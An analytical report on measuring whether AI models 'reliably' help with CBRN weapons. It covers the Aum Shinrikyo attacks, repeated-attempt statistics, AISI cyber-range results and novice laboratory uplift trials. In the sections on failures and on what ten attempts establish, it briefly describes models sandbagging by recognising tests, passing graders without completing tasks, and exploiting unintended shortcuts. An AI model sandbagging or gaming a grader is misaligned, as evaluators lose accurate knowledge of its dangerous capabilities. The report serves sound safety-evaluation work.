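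Detection did little to stop the cult. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that residents made 118 complaints in one day about smells from the cult's headquarters. Officials had asked to inspect the building the day before, but members refused to let them in. The authorities suspected the cult of abductions but lacked strong evidence, so they had not restricted its activities. Bleek reports that police collected samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo subway attack two years later.

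The cult's behaviour is also mixed evidence for the claim that unreliable methods deter attackers. According to Bleek, repeated failure did not discourage the group, and the absence of consequences emboldened it. But its leader eventually concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, and the cult came to rely on chemical weapons instead. So unreliability influenced its choice of weapon, but only after years of attempts, and it did not make the cult less violent.

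The chemical programme killed people but was never very dependable. In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway. Olson counts 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, while Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult had built a plant to produce sarin in almost military quantities, but an accident had put the plant out of service the previous summer. The cult's means of delivery in Tokyo were crude. Bleek adds that the cult tried to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents and consistently failed.

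Aum's two mass attacks suggest that it could "reliably" produce and deploy a chemical weapon, but the closed plant and the failed assassinations suggest otherwise. A requirement of consistent success might well have excluded the group, even though it killed about 20 people with sarin and injured thousands. This is a strong historical argument for acting before success becomes dependable, at least with chemical weapons.

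The biological programme supports a more cautious conclusion. The cult had money, persistence and some scientific training, but the programme had no confirmed success. Danzig attributed part of the difference between the cult's biological and chemical results to tacit knowledge. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* notes that other scholars reject such a sharp contrast because they think all scientific work requires tacit knowledge. One of them has found it even in the use of bread machines. Aum's closed chemical plant fits their view, since written instructions evidently did not make production safe or routine.

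Aum is one unusual group, and its failures owed much to carelessness. A better-organised group might have tested each stage before moving to the next. The cult might also have got advice to do this from an interactive model, and that could have been more useful than any single fact. But a model that repeated the cult's mistaken assumptions would have helped very little. The cult also had scientists and engineers, so the case cannot show how a novice would have done with or without a model's help.

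*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies the letters sent to American politicians in 2001 as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period. Investigators attributed the attack to a government researcher who took material from his own laboratory. His training and access let him skip much of the chain and avoid problems that Aum failed to solve in years of trying. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's prediction that a long chain favours powerful actors.

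Aum's record also shows why production and deployment should be assessed separately. In the biological programme, the cult probably never had anything effective to deliver, so its harmless releases are weak evidence of whether it could have deployed a working weapon. Bleek regards acquisition as the greatest obstacle and delivery as a serious second one. In the chemical programme, the cult succeeded in production, and crude delivery was enough to kill. Better delivery might have killed many more, so deployment can succeed to different degrees.

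Amazon's threshold requires reliable success at both production and deployment for every kind of CBRN weapon. For biological weapons, both steps are real obstacles, though a model that removed only the production obstacle would still be cause for concern. For chemical weapons, a group that has produced an agent may need little further help to kill people. Aum killed people without dependable deployment, so a developer that waited for evidence of it would be waiting for a capability that attackers may not need.

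## Measuring reliability across repeated attempts

A developer that wants to know whether a model can do something "reliably" has to test it more than once and decide how to count the results. The counting method can greatly change the score. A model with a 30% chance of success on each of three attempts scores 66% if one success is enough, but 3% if all three must succeed.

### Five ways to score one model

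The simplest measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which evaluators also write as pass@1. Suppose a model's true chance of success on a task is p and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the chance that all k succeed, are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Best-of-n, which keeps the best of n attempts, gives the same result as pass@n on a pass-or-fail task, provided the evaluator can recognise a success. On a task with graded marks, it raises the score even if no attempt is perfect. If a model's marks are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 16 attempts will average about 68.

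In consensus scoring, the evaluator grades only the model's most common answer. The table shows how a model with a 30% pass rate would score under each method. Ties in the consensus vote count as wrong.

| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Score with 3 attempts | Score with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Average success | 30% | 30% |
| pass@k | At least one success | 66% | 97% |
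| Best-of-n | The best attempt | 66% | 97% |
| Consensus | The most common answer | 22% | 5% to 85% |
| pass^k | Success every time | 3% | Less than 0.001% |

The consensus score over ten attempts depends heavily on whether the wrong answers agree. If the model always makes the same mistake, the right answer needs at least six of the ten votes, which happens about 5% of the time. If every wrong answer is different, two votes are enough, and the score rises to 85%.

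OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) uses several of these measures. It reports a consensus@10 score of 69% on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, a pass@100 score of 95% on questions from the company's coding interview, and a pass@1 score of 19% on a set of real software problems. Even a model with only a 3% chance of answering each coding question correctly on any given attempt would reach 95% in 100 attempts. OpenAI was still mixing measures in October 2026, when it reported its results for GPT-Rosalind-6.

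The pass rate is the closest of these measures to the ordinary meaning of "reliably", though none matches it exactly, and the developer must specify the minimum rate and the conditions. A high pass@k may come from one lucky attempt. Pass^k can be too demanding, since a model that succeeds nine times in ten is reliable by most people's standards but has a pass^10 of only 35%. If attackers can retry easily, pass@k over the number of tries they could make is a better guide to the danger.

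### What ten attempts can establish

Cyber tests provide some of the clearest published results from repeated attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

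Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at this attack, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether it would succeed only rarely or more than half the time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. The interval for that result, 26% to 88%, overlaps heavily with the first. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, an exact test gives about a 37% chance of a gap of at least three successes. Results from a second simulated network are better evidence of improvement. The earlier checkpoint could not complete the attack on that network, but the newer one did in three of ten attempts.

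Doubling the success rate on a long task may require only a small change at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate would mean the model failed 3.7% of the time at each step, and a 60% success rate would mean it failed 1.6% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the arithmetic shows why a model can go quickly from occasional to regular success.

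Small samples also complicate estimates of pass@k and pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that putting the observed pass rate straight into the formula for pass^k tends to give too high a result. They recommend estimators that consider every possible group of k attempts among the N that the evaluator made. With C successes:

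pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

pass^k ≈ (C choose k) / (N choose k)

For three successes in ten attempts, these give a pass@3 of 71% and a pass^3 of 0.8%. The pass^3 is low because only one of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contains all three successes. If the true success rate were known to be 30%, the values would be 66% and 3%. For the newer checkpoint, which had six successes, pass^3 rises to 17%. These estimates are still very uncertain because they come from the same ten attempts.

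Demonstrating high reliability takes many more attempts than demonstrating low reliability. A model with a true success rate of R succeeds n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least R, the evaluator needs enough consecutive successes that Rⁿ is 5% or less.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Consecutive successes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
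| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Demonstrating 90% reliability takes 46 attempts if the evaluator allows one failure, and 61 if the evaluator allows two. Even a model with a true success rate of 95% can easily fail such a test, since it has only about a 23% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. A developer should therefore not treat a failure to demonstrate 90% reliability as evidence that the model is unreliable.

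By the same arithmetic, it takes 29 consecutive failures to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is no more than 10%, and 299 to show that it is no more than 1%. After ten consecutive failures, the success rate could still be as high as 26%. By contrast, it is fairly easy to rule out very high reliability under the tested conditions. The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts on AISI's network, which is enough to show that it was less than 90% reliable there under that set-up.

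### Tasks, prompts and runs

AISI's ten attempts all used the same simulated network, so they provide little evidence about how the model would do on a different one. A hundred more attempts on the same network would give a much better estimate of the model's success rate there, but would still provide little evidence about other networks.

Milletarì and Kundu use an imaginary population of tasks to show how an average success rate can mislead. An AI agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Calculating pass^3 from that average gives about 4%. The correct figure is 13%, because most of the repeated successes come from the easier tasks. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging.

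They must also treat the uncertainty in the average correctly. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and makes N attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = τ² / M + q / (N × M)

Here τ² is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and q is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task shrink only the term containing q. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu found an average score of 48% with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of only 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

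With a fixed number of attempts, an evaluator has to choose between more tasks and more repeats. Suppose a model's success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the evaluator can run 200 attempts. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks give a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the average success rate, while two attempts at each of 100 tasks give about 4. The second design estimates the average more precisely, but two attempts are too few to tell which tasks the model can do dependably.

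Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. If a model always gives correct help for 30% of the phrasings a novice might use and never for the others, an evaluator who repeats one phrasing will see the model either succeed every time or fail every time. Neither result would be a fair estimate of what novices would get.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures consistency between identical runs separately from robustness to rephrased instructions. Robustness is the success rate on reworded prompts divided by the rate on the originals. Consistency on a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on that task. This equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that never completes a dangerous task would score as perfectly consistent, so a consistency score cannot show whether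 a model meets a threshold like Amazon's.

Test settings can also hide variation between runs. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, a model usually repeats much the same answer, so 20 runs may provide little more information than one.

### Research on repeated attempts in 2026

AI agents are often inconsistent from one attempt to the next. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed on all three attempts at a task (pass^3) rather than at least one (pass@3). Many models struggled with roughly half the tasks even under pass@3.

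This large fall would have been far larger if every task had been equally difficult. A model with the same chance of success on every task and a pass@3 of 50% would have a pass^3 of less than 1%. The much smaller gap in *SWE Atlas* suggests that the agents could complete some tasks dependably while repeatedly failing others. Evaluators of weapons risk should therefore find out which tasks account for the successes, because a model's ability to complete a dangerous step every time matters more than its average score across the whole test.

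*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. Results from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in multi-stage analytical work, show why these groups are useful. GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3 on one category of tasks, so it got each task either right on all three attempts or wrong on all three. On another category, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right every time, and the best agent got only 11% of tasks right every time. Most of the failures in that category recurred, so retrying would have helped little.

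More capable models are not necessarily much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in accuracy had produced only small improvements in their overall reliability score. That score combines consistency, robustness, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It is separate from accuracy, so a model whose overall score barely changed could still succeed much more often than its predecessor.

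Training can also make success more frequent without adding many new abilities. Milletarì and Kundu tested a version of the Qwen model on about 500 business tasks before and after further training. In banking support, its average pass rate rose from 48% to 62%. But across all the tasks, the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally.

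Developers have good reason to report both pass@k and the pass rate in weapons-risk tests. A developer that looked only at pass@20 could miss a change from occasional to regular success, while the pass rate alone could lead it to overlook a rare ability that further training might make dependable. Milletarì and Kundu caution, however, that pass@k does not predict how much training will help.

Many researchers still run too few tests to notice either problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 500 tasks and criticises the common practice of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run. Some researchers do not say how many runs they made.

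### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Another way to describe reliability is to ask how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a given level. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the task gets longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%.

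In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at about three hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by at least a factor of five. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the fitted curve would put the 90% horizon at a little over an hour and the 99% horizon at about four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and a curve that fits well in the middle may fit badly at the ends. If the 50% horizon was longer than 16 hours and the 80% figure was right, the curve would be flatter and the 90% horizon shorter.

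A model with an 80% horizon of three hours might complete four-fifths of three-hour tasks on every attempt and always fail the rest, rather than have an 80% chance on each task. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

AISI makes similar estimates for cyber tasks, focusing on the 80% level. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI calculates its uncertainty intervals by randomly resampling both tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time, so the intervals reflect variation in both. However, only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The model's reliability presumably declines on longer tasks, but AISI's tasks were too short to show where.

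In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. AISI's reading of METR's data gives a similar doubling time, 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and four months with it. These figures come from software and cyber tasks, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a model could help with laboratory work. The method could still be useful for the planning and analysis that precede laboratory work, if evaluators first timed experts on suitable harmless tasks.

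### What developers report about repeats

Google and Meta count repeated attempts differently for cyberattacks than for biological and chemical questions. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. By this standard, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 newer ones that simulated complete attacks.

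The number of attempts strongly affects how many challenges a model solves at least once. A model with a 1.5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 95% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 200 attempts, but only a 14% chance in ten. Repeated failure is also more reassuring when there are more attempts. If Gemini 3 Pro failed a challenge 200 times in a row, its success rate was probably below 1.5%, whereas after ten failures the rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

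Google asked each multiple-choice biology and chemistry question several times, shuffled the possible answers and reported the overall share of correct responses. Shuffling prevents a model's bias toward certain answer positions from affecting its score, but it tests only one small kind of variation between prompts. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, Google made 24 runs and estimated the average best score from 16 of them. This score reflects the model's best work, so it is not directly comparable with the biology and chemistry scores, which reflect its average work.

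Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a relatively small coding model, uses different measures for different risks. Meta used pass@10 for cyber challenges because they often have several solutions and a real attacker could try several times. The model solved 10 of 40 professional-level challenges by this measure. For chemical and biological questions, Meta reported average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

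Meta acknowledges that these intervals combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from differences between runs, so a reader can't tell whether more questions or more repeats would make the result more precise. Meta also ran one of its comparison models, Llama 4 Maverick, at a temperature of zero on these questions, so repeated runs would reveal little about how much its answers could vary. For the cyber challenges, Meta raised the temperature to get more varied attempts.

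Meta tried a range of system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model, and reported the best performance. Reporting the best result makes sense when looking for a model's full ability, but it can exaggerate reliability if the evaluators choose the prompt and measure its success on the same attempts. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 30% and the evaluators try each one ten times. On average, the highest-scoring prompt will succeed in about 53% of its attempts by chance.

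Better reporting would let outsiders notice such problems. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, developed with 23 experts from government, companies and research. The standard covers how developers describe their tests, not whether the tests are good enough.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish representative statistics for each test, usually the mean and maximum, with a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty. For full credit, developers must also report the number of runs. They should explain how they elicited the model's capabilities, including any use of best-of-N, and which safeguards were active. They should also state what result would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability.

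The standard includes the maximum because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm and an occasional high score may be an early sign of what a model could do with better tools. In an invented example, a model averages 47% but reaches 69% in one run after a slight change in the prompt's wording. The sample report concludes that the model can sometimes give expert-level responses, "though not reliably".

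A developer could meet these requirements and still leave a reader unable to judge reliability, because the mean and maximum do not show whether the model answers the same questions correctly each time. McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to plot the full distribution of results but do not require it. For a threshold that uses the word "reliably", developers should also report the success rate on each task, or at least how many tasks the model solved on every attempt, on some attempts and on none.

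### Why failures prove less than successes

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but evaluators have to check that the success is genuine. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 cyber challenges through an unintended shortcut, although Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a few attempts at autonomous tasks passed the automatic grader without completing the real task.

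Failures are harder to interpret because the test itself may cause them. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task so that it can compare results over time. Within this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest cyber tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Repeating the test many times under the original limit might not have shown that the model could do this task reliably.

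The model may also be sandbagging. If it recognises the test each time, all the attempts will share the same hidden cause of failure. Confidence intervals don't reflect this, because they measure only chance variation between attempts made under the same conditions.

Repeating a test that a model keeps failing can add little evidence that the model lacks the capability. Suppose evaluators initially think there is an even chance that a model can do a task. If it can, there is a 10% chance that poor elicitation or sandbagging would make it fail every attempt; otherwise, it would succeed half the time. After ten failures, the probability that the model can do the task falls from 50% to about 9%. After 1,000 failures it is still about 9%, because nearly all of that remaining probability comes from the possibility that the test was faulty. Evaluators would therefore learn more by trying a different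 set-up than by making the additional 990 attempts.

A low success rate, like a complete failure, is evidence only about the conditions that the evaluators tried. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which shows that it was less than 90% reliable in AISI's set-up. It might still reach 90% with more computing power or better tools, and AISI expected performance to keep improving beyond its limit of 100 million tokens. This dependence on test conditions matters most for a threshold like Amazon's.

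### A protocol for "reliably"

A developer could make "reliability" testable by publishing a rule before it sees the results. The following protocol uses a 50% success rate as an example, but the developer would choose the rate separately for each domain, considering how easily an attacker could retry. The tasks would be harmless substitutes for the difficult parts of making and using a weapon.

1. **Define success and the conditions.** The developer states what counts as completing a task, what background the user has, and how much time, money and computing power each attempt may use. It also fixes the number of attempts. Evaluators who keep testing until they like the result will reach a wrong conclusion more often than the stated confidence level implies.

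2. **Find the best set-up first.** Evaluators try different prompts, tools and settings on a practice set of tasks, using a version of the model that does not refuse. They then choose a set-up and measure its success rate on new tasks. This keeps a prompt that was merely lucky in practice from inflating the final result.

3. **Make 40 attempts, each at a different task.** Evaluators draw the tasks at random from a larger collection and use a different realistic phrasing for each. Because no task or phrasing appears twice, the usual interval for 40 independent attempts is a reasonable approximation.

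4. **Repeat a smaller set.** Evaluators choose ten tasks and make ten attempts at each with identical wording, then ten more with varied wording. The first group shows how much results change from run to run, and the second shows how much the wording matters. Evaluators can also estimate pass@k and pass^k for each task and see which ones the model always completes. They should not add these 200 attempts to the original 40 as if they were new tasks.

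5. **Investigate the failures.** Evaluators read the records of failed attempts to separate scientific mistakes from refusals, faulty tools and attempts that ran out of time. They repeat some failed tasks with a larger budget and a different set-up. If the model does much worse than its results on similar harmless work would suggest, they look for signs of sandbagging. None of these checks can prove that the model performed at its full ability.

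6. **Apply the rule.** With 14 or fewer successes in 40, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 50% in the tested set-up. With 26 or more, it can conclude that the rate is above 50%. Anything from 15 to 25 is undecided, and the developer applies the stronger safeguards while it carries out further tests. It does the same if the failures in step five leave serious doubt about the elicitation.

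7. **Publish the results.** The developer reports the number of tasks, phrasings and runs, the average and best scores, and the confidence interval. It gives details that could help an attacker to an independent third party, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

A model with a true success rate of 30% would get 14 or fewer successes in 40 attempts about 80% of the time, so the rule would not impose safeguards on every model that sometimes succeeds. A developer that wanted to protect against rarer success could set the limit at 10% instead, but it would need more attempts, because even one success in 40 would leave the result undecided.

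The protocol tests what the model can do or explain, while Amazon's threshold also depends on what a non-expert can do with its help. In a study with human participants, evaluators would have to sample people as well as tasks, prompts and runs. Forty attempts by one person would show how reliably the model helped that person, but very little about how reliably it would help anyone else.

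## Whether novices get dependable help

Researchers have to test people as well as the model to find out how dependably it helps novices. Laboratory trials with novices are rare because they take months and need a safe, fully equipped facility. Most studies assess only written answers or plans. Some recent tests have the model run simulated laboratory equipment without a novice.

### The Active Site trial

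*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere.

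An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the web and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 could use the web but no AI tools. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

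| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, and the difference between the two groups could easily have arisen by chance. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, where people who used them succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates for that task was statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but just short of significant among all participants. The result for regular attenders is a little weaker because people who stay for eight weeks may differ from those who leave, though almost the same number left each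 group.

Cell culture was also the task that came closest to testing consistency, since participants had to produce three acceptable results in a row. More than half of the internet group did this without a model. This surprised the organisers, who had expected the task to be hard for anyone who had not learned it from an experienced colleague.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because someone who never starts a task cannot complete any of its later steps. An early lead can therefore persist to the end even if the model gives no further help. The models clearly got more people started, but how much they helped after that is less clear.

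Participants with access to the models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both they and the participants without access rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, those with access became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users.

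### What a low success rate can reveal

The organisers planned the study assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so low that two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead.

A trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They would have needed well over 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent both with a model that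 cut success by three-quarters and with one that more than doubled it.

The same low rate is much more informative about reliability. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for novices with these models is at most about 13%, with 95% confidence. The conditions were also generous, since participants had a working laboratory, eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and needed to succeed only once. An evaluator who applied Amazon's threshold could therefore conclude with some confidence that mid-2025 models did not enable people like these to succeed reliably, but could not determine whether the help was significant.

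In the internet group, five of 76 people completed the sequence in two months without AI. For an estimate of expected harm, the baseline risk would already be considerable if everyone who might attempt something similar succeeded at that rate, but the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants did each task separately without having to join them into one project. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one, and the trial removed it for every participant.

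The trial also does not show how often its successful participants could have succeeded again. Asking all nine finishers to repeat the task from the start would have required few resources compared with the original trial. Nine people are too few to settle the question, but nine repeat successes would have suggested much higher reliability than one. The cell culture task offered a better opportunity for a repeat test because 95 people completed it.

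Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model's assumptions, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%.

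They ran this analysis after seeing that the main result was uninformative, so it deserves less weight than their registered outcome. It is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory. If 10% of novices can complete a task without a model, a 1.42-fold increase would raise that to about 14%, and the top of the interval would raise it to only about 26%. A developer could argue about whether either increase was significant, but could hardly call a success rate of 14% or 26% dependable.

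The trial showed no sign that modest gains on each task multiply, as they could over a long project. For the three-task core sequence, the same statistical approach gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent 1.42-fold increases would give 2.86.

### Mistakes in the models' advice

Novices might have failed because they could not carry out good advice, or because the advice was bad. The original analysis seemed to favour the first explanation, at least for assembling DNA. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials for this task, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task. If 56 people had what they needed and 44 of them still failed, laboratory skill would appear to be the main obstacle.

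Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants the trial had recorded as making the right request had asked for several alternatives, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore counted what each participant used in their last attempt.

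| Stage of the task | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to use models | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used a correct combination | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had been working with a combination or method that could not succeed. This was a systematic error, because neither greater manual skill nor repeated attempts would have helped unless they changed the plan. The other 17 failed after making workable choices.

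If those choices are treated as given, 12 of 29 people (41%) succeeded at the hands-on part, roughly twice the 21% under the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as 41%", and the caution is justified because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. If so, the others would have done worse even with the right materials. With only 29 people, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 61%.

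Counting only the last attempt could also make the hands-on success rate look better than it was. Someone might have started with the right combination, made an error in technique, concluded that the combination was wrong and switched to one that could not work. The reanalysis would attribute that failure to the choice of materials, even though poor technique led to it. It is hard to say how often this happened.

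The conversations support the claim that the models were at least sometimes at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed the incorrect advice, and reported that novices with models requested their first materials for this task sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Choosing the materials was a purely computational problem, so better models should be able to solve it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also cope better with poorly written prompts, which may matter most for novices because they, unlike experts, may leave out a detail the answer depends on. A model that answers vague questions correctly is more dependable for novices, the people the thresholds describe.

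The reanalysis does not show that 2026 models would make novices successful in the laboratory, and testing that would require another trial. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as before. More than half would still have failed, and assembling DNA was only one of the three tasks in the core sequence.

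### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that AI can make novices dangerous often point to tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this term covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. Their team of SecureBio scientists estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common faults takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

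They also distinguish manual skill from expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. A language model can't transfer manual skill directly, though it can suggest how to practise, and it might supply much of the unwritten judgement. The dispute therefore depends partly on which skills a dangerous project needs. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that a lack of laboratory experience is therefore a weak defence.

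They argue that these basics are easy to acquire, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international engineering biology competition. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but degree students have years of teaching, and most competitors presumably have mentors and a functioning laboratory. The cell culture result from the Active Site trial is better evidence, because 42 of 76 novices succeeded at a supposedly tacit skill using only the internet for instruction.

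The best evidence on the other side comes from the same trial. Even on the reanalysis, 17 of 29 people failed after choosing correctly, with weeks to practise and as many attempts as they could fit in. Participants in both groups preferred videos to text, which suggests they needed to see how to do things. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of that period had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test before the trial began. If advice were the only obstacle, more than four of 77 people should have finished with a model that good.

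Part of the answer may be that a high score on expert-written questions does not guarantee good advice for a novice. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can ask a precise question and reject a bad answer, while a novice may not know that anything is missing. In that case, the model has the relevant knowledge but does not dependably convey it, so the failure is not quite explained by the novice's lack of manual skill or by gaps in the model's knowledge.

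In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found a similar problem when no novice was involved. Their company, Gamow Labs, built 20 tasks from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to decide what the researchers should do next. (The test is separate from the older LAB-Bench questions that several developers use.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give.

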